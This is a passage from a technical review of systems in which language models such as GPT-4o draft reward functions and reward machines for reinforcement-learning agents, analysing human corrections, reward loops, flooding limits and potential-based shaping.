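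The researchers also did preparatory work for this study. GPT-4o received a list of the variables that describe the car and the track, rather than the game's code, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into naming these variables well and adding comments. Acting on human feedback also takes a long time. The researchers estimate that a full training run of 1,500 epochs takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The runs within the search lasted 300 epochs, which would take about two days at the same pace.

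*CRAFT* (2025), a method for training teams of robots, relies on another kind of preparation, a prompt that includes a description of the environment, an example reward function and a set of helper functions. For a task where robots lift a pot together, whoever wrote the helpers had already recognised that tilt matters and included one that calculates it. The language model can then reward the robots for keeping the pot level without working out the geometry.

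Text2Reward similarly needs an expert to start by representing the environment as a set of Python classes. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that break long tasks into parts, calls this an "expert abstraction". When Xie and colleagues tested human feedback on a difficult block-stacking task, they took three drafts from each of their two prompts and gave two rounds of comments. They wrote the comments themselves but, as an ordinary user would, looked only at the video and the learning curve, not the code.

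*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of the automated systems. The system stores useful parts of reward functions in a pool, so it can keep a good part even when the function it came from fails. People don't comment on the drafts, but they still supply the task description, the environment code and the success metric.

| Study | What people supplied before the first draft | What people did afterwards |
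|---|---|---|
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, ARM-FM | Mission text, interface details, checklists for the critic | Corrected machines in three of seven logged rows, approved one more, tuned training settings for at least one task |
| Ma and colleagues, Eureka | Task text, environment code, success metric, tuned training settings | Nothing in the 29-task benchmark; planned the training stages for pen spinning |
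| Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, Gran Turismo | A deliberately vague task text, named and annotated variables | One written comment per round |
| *CRAFT* | Environment description, example reward function, helper functions | The model refines the reward from learning curves |
| Xie and colleagues, Text2Reward | Python description of the environment, task text, expert-written examples for one of the two prompts | Two rounds of comments on the block-stacking task |
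| Liu and colleagues, MLREF | Task text, environment code, success metric | Nothing during the search |

The table has no column for time, and its units, such as rows of a log and rounds of comments, are hard to compare. But it suggests why some systems need more intervention than others. Eureka and MLREF, which need no comments, can train agents and score them with a success metric that somebody wrote in advance. Gran Turismo had no such metric, and a person commented in every round. ARM-FM's critic reads drafts but gets no training results, so when a draft looked reasonable but trained badly, a person had to report the problem. Eureka uses its training report to rescale rewards without help, which is close to what a person did for Meta-World. Some of ARM-FM's three interventions may therefore be due more to how its loop works than to the limits of what GPT-4o could write.

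People who design rewards without a language model make many more adjustments. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) includes a study in which 11 participants tuned the weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Each participant went through between 5 and 89 rounds of tuning, with a median of 54, compared with two rounds of comments in Text2Reward. The comparison is loose, because changing a few weights is a smaller step than having a whole function rewritten, and because some participants had a tool that measured how well their reward matched an expert's preferences. The tool also relied on human work, since the expert had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better one in each.

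The need for people also depends on which model writes the rewards, and the best log comes from an old one. GPT-4o wrote all of ARM-FM's machines outside XLand-MiniGrid. Liu and colleagues tested MLREF with GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on three tasks. Averaged over the three, performance fell to 40.9% of what the newer model achieved. The drop was very uneven:

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o |
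|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot runs forward) | 12.47 | 10.77 |
| Block Stack (two hands stack two blocks) | 0.313 | 0.101 |
| Bottle Cap (two hands open a bottle) | 0.987 | 0.041 |

The Ant scores measure forward progress, and the other two are success rates. On Bottle Cap, a person would have had good reason to step in with GPT-4o but almost no reason to with the newer model. This experiment measured automated refinement of ordinary reward code, so it can't show how many of ARM-FM's three corrections a newer model would have made unnecessary.

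A better model does not remove the need for human correction on every task. Liu and colleagues also ran Eureka and a third automated system, RF-Agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On Block Stack, none of the three systems succeeded in more than about a third of attempts. On DoorCloseOutward, the best success rate was 41.5%. In Eureka's description, that task is also to open a closed door, but its metric is the same as for DoorCloseInward. Liu and colleagues say they followed Eureka's environment settings. If they also kept its wording, a person might have helped just by correcting the description. The task is also physically harder, though, because the hands have to catch the door's handle.

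## What does adding a missing event repair?

In UnlockPickup, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box in the next room. GPT-4o's first reward machine for the task had no move for dropping the key. After a person pointed this out, GPT-4o added a move back to the previous stage. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that the agent then solved the task. In the corrected machine, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key and a penalty of 0.1 for dropping it before opening the door. The log doesn't show whether the person or the model chose that penalty. The choice matters because a drop move with the wrong reward can be worse than no drop move.

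### Four ways to treat a dropped key

An agent could pick up the key on one step, drop it on the next, and repeat this forever. With γ = 0.99, each round counts for 0.99² = 0.9801 as much as the round before.

| Treatment of a dropped key | Picking up | Dropping | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move for it | +0.1, once only | Nothing | 0.1 |
| Move back, no payment | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0 |
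| Move back, matching penalty | +0.1 | −0.1 | (0.1 − 0.099) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.05 |
| Exact potential-based payments | +0.099 | −0.1 | 0 |

Without a transition for dropping the key, the machine stays in its "has key" stage while the key lies on the floor. The agent can't exploit this, since it gets the 0.1 reward only once, but the missing transition makes learning harder. The policy receives the current stage as an input, so it is still told to open the door. The best policy is to go back for the key, because the door needs it, but picking it up again gives no reward. This problem comes up often in early training, because ARM-FM's grid-world agents start by acting at random and drop is one of their six actions. An agent holding the key has only about a 3% chance of going 20 steps without trying to drop it.

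Agents can sometimes do well despite the omission, though. ARM-FM's reward machine for KeyCorridor also has no transition for losing the key, even after a person helped revise it, but its agent still came close to a perfect score.

Adding the move with zero reward corrects the stage but creates a loop worth 5.0, far more than a final reward of 1. The agent's return passes 1 at its twelfth pickup, on step 23. A time limit doesn't help much, since 300 steps of looping are worth about 4.8. This would be an easy mistake to make in ARM-FM, whose format lists only non-zero rewards, so a new move has zero reward unless somebody adds a number. Under the critic's checklist, "penalties or zero-rewards" are both acceptable for setbacks, although another item is a check for whether the reward sizes allow reward hacking.

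With the matching penalty, each round earns 0.1 and then loses 0.099 after discounting. The loop totals 0.05, less than the 0.1 for picking up the key and standing still. Dropping the key never helps, because the agent loses 0.1 immediately and can only earn the same 0.1 back later, at a discount. So the correction removes any incentive to loop, even though the loop's value isn't exactly zero.

The exact version gives holding the key a potential of 0.1, so the payments cancel however long the agent waits before dropping it.

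Nobody has to choose these numbers by hand. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, have a language model write the reward machine, then calculate potentials from the machine itself. The value of a stage u is

v(u) = max γ_RM (r + v(u′)),

where the maximum is over the moves out of u, r is a move's payment and u′ is the stage it leads to. Final stages have value 0, and γ_RM is a separate discount of 0.9 per move. If a task takes three moves and only the last pays 1, the stages are worth 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. Moving from the first stage to the second then adds 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.729, or about 0.073, and falling back adds 0.99 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.088. After discounting, an agent that does both ends up with the same shaping total as one that stood still for two steps. However, the potential falls only if the machine changes stage, so this method gets the size of the penalty right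 without supplying a missing drop move.

### Does the corrected machine preserve the best policy?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that it does, if no loop of stages has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything an unfinished attempt can collect. According to the proof sketch, the first condition stops the agent from gaining reward by going in circles, and the second makes finishing the better option. The intermediate rewards then act as potential-based shaping.

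This reasoning works reasonably well without discounting, in a deterministic task with no unavoidable penalties on the way to the goal. Every policy that finishes then earns the same sparse reward, so all of them are optimal. With discounting, the sparse reward favours the fastest route, but a machine can still reward a slower one even when the task meets both conditions.

In DoorKey, the distortion was a single wasted step, but a reward for an optional event can do more damage. The KeyCorridor machine gives an agent carrying the key 0.25 for crossing a purple door, then 0.5 for opening a red door. It also lets the agent go straight to the red door. Suppose the purple door is out of the way on some map, and the environment gives its reward of 1 as soon as the red door opens. The agent would then gain by taking a detour of up to 18 steps to collect the 0.25. Raising the final reward would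 shorten the longest detour worth taking, but ruling out detours entirely would take a final reward of about 25.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that all their machines satisfy the proposition. Adding up the payments in the machines they print gives a more mixed result:

| Machine | Has a move for lost progress? | Highest total around a loop | Most the agent can collect before the final payment, without looping | Final payment |
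|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Yes, dropping the key | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Yes, dropping the key | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | Yes, dropping either key | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 |
| KeyCorridor | No | No loops | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium (reading payments by event) | No | No loops | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | Yes, at each stage before success | +0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The shortfalls in the last column are probably minor. The environment adds its own reward for success, and a small final reward does little harm when the agent has to pass through the earlier stages anyway.

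The Meta-World loop is a more serious fault. The robot arm gets 0.2 for moving near the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go. Letting go returns the reward machine to its starting stage even though the gripper is still near the object, so the arm can get the 0.2 again. At γ = 0.99, a three-step loop would be worth about 6.9, while the rewards for completing the task add up to 2.9 before discounting. A real gripper takes longer to close and open, and at ten steps per loop the value falls to between 2 and 2.5. Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't report any agent doing this, and their agents reached high success rates on most of the Meta-World tasks. But the loop remained even after a person had adjusted this machine's rewards. Returning the machine to the "near object" stage when the arm lets go would bring the loop's total to zero.

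### Why do drafts leave out lost progress?

Task descriptions usually give the steps towards the goal and leave out the ways an agent can undo its progress. The Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup*, the task's documentation page, describes the task as unlocking a door and then picking up a box in another room. The agent's instruction is only to pick up a box of a given color. Neither mentions the key or dropping it. The page also lists the drop action as "Unused", although the agent can hold only one object and must put down the key before it can take the box. The table isn't reliable, since it also lists toggle, which opens the door, as unused. There is no evidence that GPT-4o relied on this page, and ARM-FM's prompt for DoorKey does list drop among the actions.

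ARM-FM's instructions may have contributed to the omission. They ask for as few stages and moves as possible, with irrelevant events grouped under an "else" rule that leaves the machine where it is. A machine can cover a dropped key with that rule and still be valid. The critic has to check that the machine either handles each important change explicitly or covers it with "else", so a draft that ignores dropping can pass that check. The instructions don't make the omission inevitable, though, since the machines for DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup do have drop moves.

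Someone reviewing a draft can look for missing events by asking four questions at each stage:

- Can the agent undo a step? In DoorKey, it can close the door again. The machine has no move for this, although a person checked it and found it correct. The omission does little harm, because the door is no longer locked and the agent can reopen it with one action.
- Can the agent lose something it needs? The dropped key in UnlockPickup is the obvious case.
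- Can it earn the same payment twice? The Meta-World loop shows that this can happen even when every setback has a penalty.
- What if time runs out? An agent with fixed payments keeps whatever it has collected, while exact shaping requires the potential to return to zero. The environment's final reward can also shrink. In UnlockPickup, success pays 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), so finishing on the last step pays only 0.1, the same as picking up the key.

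Whether dropping an object should be penalised depends on the stage of the task. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent picks up a ball that blocks the door, then has to put it down before it can take the key. The Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup* lists drop as unused, even though the agent needs it here. A general penalty for dropping things would punish this required step. ARM-FM's machine avoids this by penalising the loss of the key only while the door is still locked.

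A language model can probably answer some of these questions itself. For each stage of a machine, Parac and colleagues used one to estimate whether each lasting condition, such as a drawer being open, is true on arrival and whether a single action can change it. The resulting probabilities matched an expert's in 119 of 120 runs, and the one failure was a formatting error. They wanted to keep track of the stage when the image detector makes mistakes, but asking whether a single action can change "the agent is holding the key" would also reveal the missing drop move.

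### Can software find the missing events?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work. It uses a program called a model checker, which explores every sequence of events that a model of the environment allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For UnlockPickup, the rule could be that the agent is holding the key whenever the machine is in its "has key" stage. If the model allowed dropping the key, the checker would find a counterexample (a sequence that breaks the rule) in which the agent picks up the key and then drops it.

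*RM-VLM* contains the closest test on generated reward machines. Parac and colleagues compared machines written by Gemma-4-31B, an open model, with machines written by experts, on 12 tasks with 10 runs each. They counted two machines as equivalent if they accepted the same minimal successful sequences of up to 15 steps.

| How the model wrote the machine | Equivalent to the expert's |
|---|---|
| One machine per subtask, then combined, using the expert's list of events | 120 of 120 |
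| The same, using a list of events that the model wrote | 114 of 120 |
| One machine for the whole task, using the expert's list of events | 87 of 120 |

The six failures in the middle row were malformed machines, such as ones where the same event led to two different stages. Most of the failures in the bottom row came from three robot tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order, such as opening both a drawer and a window. The model failed all 30 runs on those tasks when it wrote a single machine. So the comparison does catch structural faults, and splitting up the task seems to prevent many of them.

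The comparison is less useful for correcting a draft on a new task, because it requires an expert's machine, and anyone who has one could train on it directly. It also leaves out reward values, so it can't distinguish a drop with no penalty from one with a penalty. And because it covers only minimal successful sequences, it may never include an attempt in which the agent loses the key and recovers it. Parac and colleagues trained their agents on the expert machines, so their results don't show how well the generated ones would have worked.

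Researchers have used model checkers on related kinds of generated automata. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022) used the model checker NuSMV to check controllers, which choose actions instead of assigning rewards. It warns that correct drafts may fail because the language model and the environment model use different words for the same event. *PAT-Agent* (2025) had language models write formal models of software systems, then gave the language models counterexamples to use in repairs. The user had to state the expected result of each check. The strongest single language model wrote code that failed to compile in 25% of cases, but after repeated repairs the system satisfied all the specified requirements.

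Counterexamples also seem to be particularly useful feedback. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) asked a language model 65 safety questions about a dialysis machine and gave it a chance to correct wrong answers. The model corrected 18.5 percentage points more answers (about 12 questions) when shown a concrete situation in which its answer failed than when told which requirement was broken. The person who corrected UnlockPickup similarly described an agent that picks up the key and then drops it. That may be why a short comment was enough, although the dialysis experiment did not involve reward functions.

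Another approach is to check a draft against recorded events. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that searches for a reward machine consistent with a sample of event sequences and their rewards, and compatible with automata that a language model wrote. If the sample included a sequence in which an agent dropped the key, reached the door and received no reward, the algorithm would have to reject any machine that rewarded the agent at the door in that sequence. Training records can also reveal faults without a formal search, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* flags only flooding, interface mistakes and weak shaping during refinement, and has no category for a missing event.

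None of these studies ran a model checker on a generated reward machine to look for lost progress. Such a check could also miss the error, because a person who forgets that the agent can drop the key may leave dropping out of the environment model too. The simulator already includes dropping, so a script could take random actions there and record every step at which the machine is in its "has key" stage but the agent's hands are empty. For UnlockPickup, this would probably expose the missing move within a few attempts, before any training. Somebody would still have to state what should be true at each stage, though the instructions GPT-4o writes for each stage could provide a first version.

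## When does a reward need more progress signals or different values?

An agent that never finishes its task may have found no reward that leads it towards the end, or it may have found one that is worth more to collect repeatedly than finishing is. The success rate is zero in both cases, so a person has to look at which rewards the agent received to tell them apart. ARM-FM's log contains a correction for each problem. In KeyCorridor, a person asked for more progress signals, and in Meta-World, a person kept the same events but changed their reward values.

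### Too few payments in KeyCorridor

In KeyCorridor, the agent has to search the rooms off a corridor for a key, return to the corridor, unlock the right door and reach the goal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe GPT-4o's first reward machine for this task as "too sparse". A person advised GPT-4o to "define intermediate rewards" and suggested "crossing doors" or "entering new rooms" as progress signals. GPT-4o then wrote a machine that gives 0.1 when the agent stands on a purple door without the key, 0.2 when it picks up the key, 0.25 when it stands on the purple door with the key, and 0.5 when it opens a red door. The first machine isn't public, so we can't tell which of these rewards are new, but the two for the purple door match the advice closely.

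The advice was more general than the resulting code. Entering a new room is progress on any map where the agent has to search for something, but GPT-4o's labelling code checks for a door of one color. If another map had a green door in front of the key, the agent would miss more than the 0.1, because the purple door is the only way out of the machine's first stage. The agent could fetch the key and open the red door without receiving any of the machine's rewards. A reviewer would need to know whether the colors stay the same from map to map.

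### Why does chance rarely reach a distant reward?

Suppose a task has four stages, and an agent acting at random gets through each stage in one attempt out of ten. It will finish the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. If each stage has its own reward, the agent receives the first one after about ten attempts and can learn to reach it reliably. It then needs about ten more attempts to find the second reward, and so on. Finding all four rewards takes about 40 attempts, plus the time needed to learn each stage. In general, if there are k stages and the chance of passing each one is p, intermediate rewards cut the search from roughly 1/pᵏ attempts to k/p. These numbers are only an illustration, since real stages differ in difficulty and agents don't learn them so neatly.

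Distance alone can have the same effect. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, agents trained without shaping nearly always solved DoorKey on the 5×5 grid but rarely on the 8×8 grid.

An agent also explores less as training goes on. In ARM-FM's grid worlds, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 1% over the first 3.5 million of 10 million training steps. An agent that hasn't found the goal by then has few random actions left to find it with.

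Training records from UnlockToUnlock, the ARM-FM task with two locked doors, show how progress signals help. The agent first learned to collect the machine's intermediate rewards, while its success rate stayed low. Once it could reliably complete the sequence of steps, its success rate rose sharply.

A frequent reward still has to track progress on the task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent at every step for how closely a picture of the grid matched a description of the finished task, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Agents trained on this reward made no progress on any of the tasks tested, probably because CLIP is poor at judging spatial relations in such abstract pictures. In the multi-task experiment on XLand-MiniGrid, agents that were told what to do at each stage but received none of the machine's rewards learned little, and they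 did worse as the number of tasks grew.

### Can the model measure progress itself?

The person in KeyCorridor told GPT-4o what might count as progress. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to work this out alone. Their system, ProgressCounts, has GPT-4-Turbo write a function that returns one number for each stage of a task and indicates whether that number should rise or fall. In the SwingCup task, for example, two robot hands have to grip a cup by its handles and turn it. A good progress function would measure how close the hands are to the handles and how far the cup still has to turn.

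ProgressCounts uses these numbers to compute a bonus instead of using them directly as rewards. It divides their range into about 1,000 bins, counts how often training has visited each bin, and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the count. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for reaching levels of progress that it has rarely reached. Later stages have finer bins, which encourages more exploration near the goal. The agent still receives the task's own sparse reward for success.

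Sarukkai and colleagues tested ProgressCounts on the 20 two-handed tasks of Bi-DexHands, which also supplied most of the tasks in Eureka's evaluation. For each task, they generated four progress functions, trained an agent with each and kept the most successful. Over five training runs, the average success rate was 0.59, which they report as 4% higher than Eureka's and 13% higher than with the benchmark's human-written rewards. Eureka needed 80 reward functions per task to reach its best result, so ProgressCounts used a twentieth as many. The 80 come from a single Eureka search, whereas Ma and colleagues originally ran five searches per task.

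Each task needed only a one-sentence description from a person, but people also wrote three helper functions for the whole benchmark. Two measure distances and one measures the angle between two orientations. When Sarukkai and colleagues removed these functions from the prompt, success on the throwing task CatchUnderarm fell from 0.76 to zero. The model had averaged the object's velocity into its measure of progress, even though velocity did not directly affect success. Success on two other tasks barely changed.

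### Why not pay for progress directly?

Sarukkai and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which was to add up the progress numbers and use the sum as the reward. In another test, they counted visits without a progress function, using a general-purpose method to group similar states. The table gives the average success rate and the rates for four of the tasks.

| Task | Counts over progress bins | Progress as the reward | Counts without a progress function |
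|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Kettle | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BottleCap | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| DoorOpenOutward | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| CatchUnderarm | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Kettle, BottleCap and DoorOpenOutward account for nearly 90% of the gap between the first two columns. The last two columns also come from one training run per task, so a few unlucky runs could have widened the gap. On BottleCap and DoorOpenOutward, counting visits worked equally well without a progress function. Exploration seems to have been enough for those tasks, and rewarding progress seems to have made them harder. On CatchUnderarm, rewarding progress worked slightly better.

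Sarukkai and colleagues blame the scaling and weighting of the numbers. A sum might combine a distance of 0.3 metres with an angle of 1.5 radians, and whichever number varies more will dominate the reward, even if it matters less. A visit count depends only on the bin, so it is less sensitive to such mistakes. The bonus also shrinks with repeated visits, to a tenth of its original size after 100 visits and a hundredth after 10,000, so an agent can't earn much for long by staying in one place.

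GPT-4-Turbo was better at choosing what to measure than at estimating its scale. ProgressCounts normally sets the range of each progress number with a fixed rule. When Sarukkai and colleagues had the model write the bins itself, success on SwingCup fell from 0.97 to zero because it guessed the wrong ranges for several quantities. Success on the other two tasks in this test hardly changed.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt to have GPT-4o write a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current subtask, and an overall progress function Φ. The system uses Φ as the potential in potential-based shaping and adds a bonus for success, so the best policy stays the same however badly GPT-4o measures progress. The code identifies the subtask from the current state alone, so it can handle lost progress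 without a separate event. If the agent drops an object and Φ falls, the shaping term automatically penalizes the agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran five random seeds per task on robot arms in Meta-World and ManiSkill. On two of the harder tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, their agents succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts, while the methods they compared against stayed below 15%. One of those methods was Text2Reward, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention any human comments on its reward functions in these tests, so the comparison doesn't show how well those functions would have done after human correction.

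They also tried using Φ itself as the reward. Agents' success rates rose at first and then fell, while the total reward per attempt kept rising. The agents were learning to collect rewards for progress without finishing the task.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in basic Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting training with Φ(s) added to the agent's estimate of each state's value. A good progress function therefore gives the agent a head start, but a badly scaled one gives it wrong estimates to unlearn, so the function's values can still affect how long training takes. The proof covers Q-learning with one stored value per state and action, whereas the experiments used neural networks and other algorithms, so it explains the experimental results only loosely.

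These methods, along with results on KeyCorridor, suggest that a person doesn't always have to supply progress signals. Sarukkai and colleagues trained agents on KeyCorridorS3R3, the version in ARM-FM's log, using NovelD, an established exploration method that needs a measure of how unfamiliar a state is. With progress bins as the measure, agents reached a reward of 0.75 after about 2 million steps, though the helper functions for this benchmark included one that finds the shortest path through the grid, which is a considerable hint. But agents using random network distillation, a measure that involves no knowledge of the task, reached the same reward after about 5 million steps. In ARM-FM's experiments, an agent with a different exploration bonus made no progress on KeyCorridor. The algorithms and settings differ too much for a fair comparison, but a reward that is too sparse for one training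 method may be adequate for another.

### The right events with the wrong values in Meta-World

With GPT-4o's original reward values, the robot arm in Meta-World could grasp an object and then fail to move it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues judged the rewarded events appropriate, and a person kept those events but rescaled some of the values.

They call the problem a local minimum, meaning that small changes to the policy made the agent's results worse even though a much better policy existed. The machine pays only when the agent moves between stages, so the arm earns nothing extra by continuing to hold the object. But once it has grasped the object, it has something to lose. In the corrected machine, bringing the object near the goal pays 0.8 and letting go of it costs 0.4. Suppose the arm tries to carry the object and succeeds with probability p, dropping it otherwise. Ignoring discounting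 and second attempts, carrying is better than staying still if

0.8p > 0.4(1 − p),

which means that p must be above one third. If reaching the goal area paid only 0.2, p would have to be above two thirds. An arm that is still learning will drop the object often, so with the smaller payment it would more likely learn to stay still. The original values aren't public, and the 0.2 is only an example.

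Lowering the penalty would also make carrying more attractive, but it would increase the net reward for repeatedly grasping and letting go. Raising the later rewards avoids this problem. The corrected machine follows this pattern, giving 0.2 for approaching the object, 0.4 for grasping it, 0.8 for bringing it near the goal and 1.5 for success, so each reward is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The person may have chosen the values for that reason, but the log doesn't include an explanation.

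More progress signals might have worked too. The machine gives no reward between the grasp and the arrival near the goal, so the arm has to carry the object most of the way before it gets any more reward. KeyCorridor has the same problem on a larger scale. Rewarding each bit of distance covered, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, would reward the first small movement in the right direction. A person who sees an arm grasp an object and stop therefore can't tell from that alone which correction to make.

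### How large can a repeated payment be?

The values are more dangerous in ordinary reward code, where an agent may receive a payment at every step. Suppose it gets w for each step that it holds an object. If it holds the object for ever, the total is

w + γw + γ²w + … = w / (1 − γ).

If it finishes the task instead, it gets R once and the attempt ends. Finishing is better only if R is larger than w / (1 − γ), or

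w < (1 − γ)R.

With R = 10 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1. A reward of 0.2 per step for holding is above that limit, and holding forever would be worth a discounted total of 20, more than the final reward of 10. These numbers are illustrative and assume that attempts have no step limit.

The limit depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. With R still at 10, it is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. The same reward function could therefore work in one project and keep the agent from finishing in another with a higher γ.

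A step limit caps what the agent can earn by holding the object, but the same condition decides whether waiting is better. If the agent delays finishing by one step, it gains w but its final reward shrinks from R to γR, so it does better to wait if w is larger than (1 − γ)R. The same is true at each later step, so the best policy is then to hold the object until the last moment before finishing. An agent that is still learning may never get the timing right and run out of time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* similarly warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts and delayed endings.

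In DoorKey, with a final reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01 per step. One of the drafts described earlier gave exactly 0.01 per step for holding the key. Another gave 0.02 for each step forward, which averages more than the limit for any agent that moves forward on more than half its steps.

### How can a new progress signal cause flooding?

The same arithmetic shows how adding progress signals can create a need to change the values. The advice in KeyCorridor was to reward the agent for crossing doors. In a reward machine that is fairly safe, because crossing the door moves the machine to the next stage, where the same payment is no longer available. In ordinary code with no record of earlier crossings, the agent could earn the payment again and again. It could step off the door square, turn around in two actions and step back on, which takes four steps. For a payment b that the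 agent can earn every m steps, the condition becomes

b < (1 − γᵐ)R.

With m = 4, γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, the limit is about 0.039. If each door crossing earned 0.1, an agent that went back and forth forever would collect a discounted total of about 2.5, which is more than the final reward. A correction meant to help the agent find the goal would then encourage it to avoid the goal. The signal is therefore better described as "entering new rooms", provided that the code tracks which rooms are new.

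Several small signals can also add up to more than the limit. Suppose a person asks for separate rewards of 0.004 per step for holding the key, facing the door and standing near it. Each is well under the DoorKey limit of 0.01, but an agent that stands in front of the door with the key collects all three, for a total of 0.012 per step, and gets more reward by leaving the door shut. A reviewer should therefore add up all the rewards the agent can collect at once, especially after somebody adds a new term.

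The condition also explains why using progress as the reward causes trouble. If Φ runs from 0 to 1 and the agent receives it at every step, stopping at 0.9 is worth about 89 over a 500-step attempt at γ = 0.99, the settings Zhang and colleagues used with one of their two training algorithms. If success ends the attempt, the success bonus would have to be very large to outweigh that. Under the potential-based version, an agent that stops at 0.9 receives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9, or −0.009, per step, so it gains nothing by waiting.

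A person can fix a reward term that is too large by reducing it, giving it only once, or converting it to a potential-based term. Reducing it is the simplest edit but may leave the signal too weak to learn from. Giving it only once keeps the signal large but requires code that records what the agent has already done. Only the potential-based term guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

A reward function can pass the test and still be bad, because the test only compares finishing with one alternative and doesn't measure whether the policy will learn to finish during training. The Meta-World arm got stuck even though it received no reward for holding its object.

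### Can software choose the values?

Language models can adjust values themselves when given training results, as Eureka did when it rescaled the speed and height terms for its running humanoid. Other systems do most of the arithmetic outside the model.

*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) describes one such method. A language model proposes the terms of a reward function and their initial parameters. During training, the system looks for cases where the reward function and the language model rank the robot's attempts differently, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the disagreement. In a peg-insertion task, for example, it increased a parameter to encourage the robot to line the peg up with the hole. The researchers also applied the method to reward functions that Text2Reward had generated without examples, and report that it consistently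 improved final performance. Because the parameters change as the robot learns, the method can act partly as a curriculum, emphasising different parts of the task at different times.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R\**, separate the search for a reward function's structure from the search for its parameters. They argue that a reward function needs both the right logic and the right numbers, and that there are too many possible combinations to search for both together efficiently. For the structure, the system keeps a population of reward functions divided into modules. A language model edits these functions, and the system also swaps modules between them. For the parameters, the language model writes several critic functions that pick the better of the pieces of agent behaviour they are given. The critics vote, and the system keeps only the comparisons with a high-confidence result.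 It then tunes the parameters so that the reward function agrees with those comparisons.

Li and colleagues report that their reward functions outperformed human-written ones on a range of robot control tasks. Voting among the critics should remove some individual mistakes, but it is less likely to remove a mistake they all share, which is a real risk when one language model writes every critic.

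MLREF, the 2026 system with a pool of reusable reward parts, relies more on measured performance. Its reward function is a weighted sum of modules,

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K,

and each weight combines two scores. For one score, the language model picks the modules it considers relevant and proposes weights for them. For the other, the system calculates how closely the module's reward and the agent's performance rose and fell together during the previous training run. It allows for a delay between the two, because an agent may learn a skill some time before it benefits from it. It also compares changes in the two curves, and smooths the scores so that one odd run doesn't overturn the weights.

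This should catch some cases of flooding. If the reward for holding an object rises throughout training while the success rate stays flat, the correlation will be low and the module will lose weight. But a module can score well without being useful, because anything the agent does more often as it improves will correlate with its performance.

Liu and colleagues tested this part of MLREF by letting the language model choose the weights alone.

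| Task | Weights from both scores | Weights from the language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.47 | 11.68 |
| Bottle Cap | 0.987 | 0.829 |
| Block Stack | 0.313 | 0.044 |

With the model's own weights, the agents kept an average of 63.9% of the full system's performance. They kept 94% and 84% on two of the three tasks. Most of the loss came from the third, Block Stack, where the full system's results varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.244 over five seeds). The measured scores seem to help, but three tasks are too few to say how much.

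MLREF also needs a success metric that changes during training. If the metric counts only successes and the agent never succeeds, the metric stays at zero and no module's reward can correlate with it. This was the case in KeyCorridor before the correction. Such an agent needs a new progress signal or a better way of exploring before a person or program can use its results to tune the reward's values.

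## Which form of human feedback helps most?

In KeyCorridor, a person typed a sentence of advice and GPT-4o rewrote the reward machine. In Meta-World, a person apparently changed the numbers directly. People can also choose between videos of trained agents, or write a reward function for the model to start from. These four forms differ in what the person needs to know and how much work is left to the model.

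| Form | What the person must know | What the person does | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark in words | What good behaviour looks like, and how to describe the fault | Watches a trained agent and types a comment | Which terms to change, and by how much |
| Choice between videos | What good behaviour looks like | Watches several agents and picks the best, and sometimes the worst | The reason for the choice, then which terms to change |
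| Hand-written reward to start from | Which variables matter and how to turn them into a reward | Writes a whole function before the search | How to improve it |
| Direct edit of the code | Which line causes the fault and what a change would do | Changes that line | Nothing |

The Text2Reward and Eureka trials date from 2023. They show how each form of feedback works, but a 2026 model might make better use of the same feedback.

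### What can a remark in words fix?

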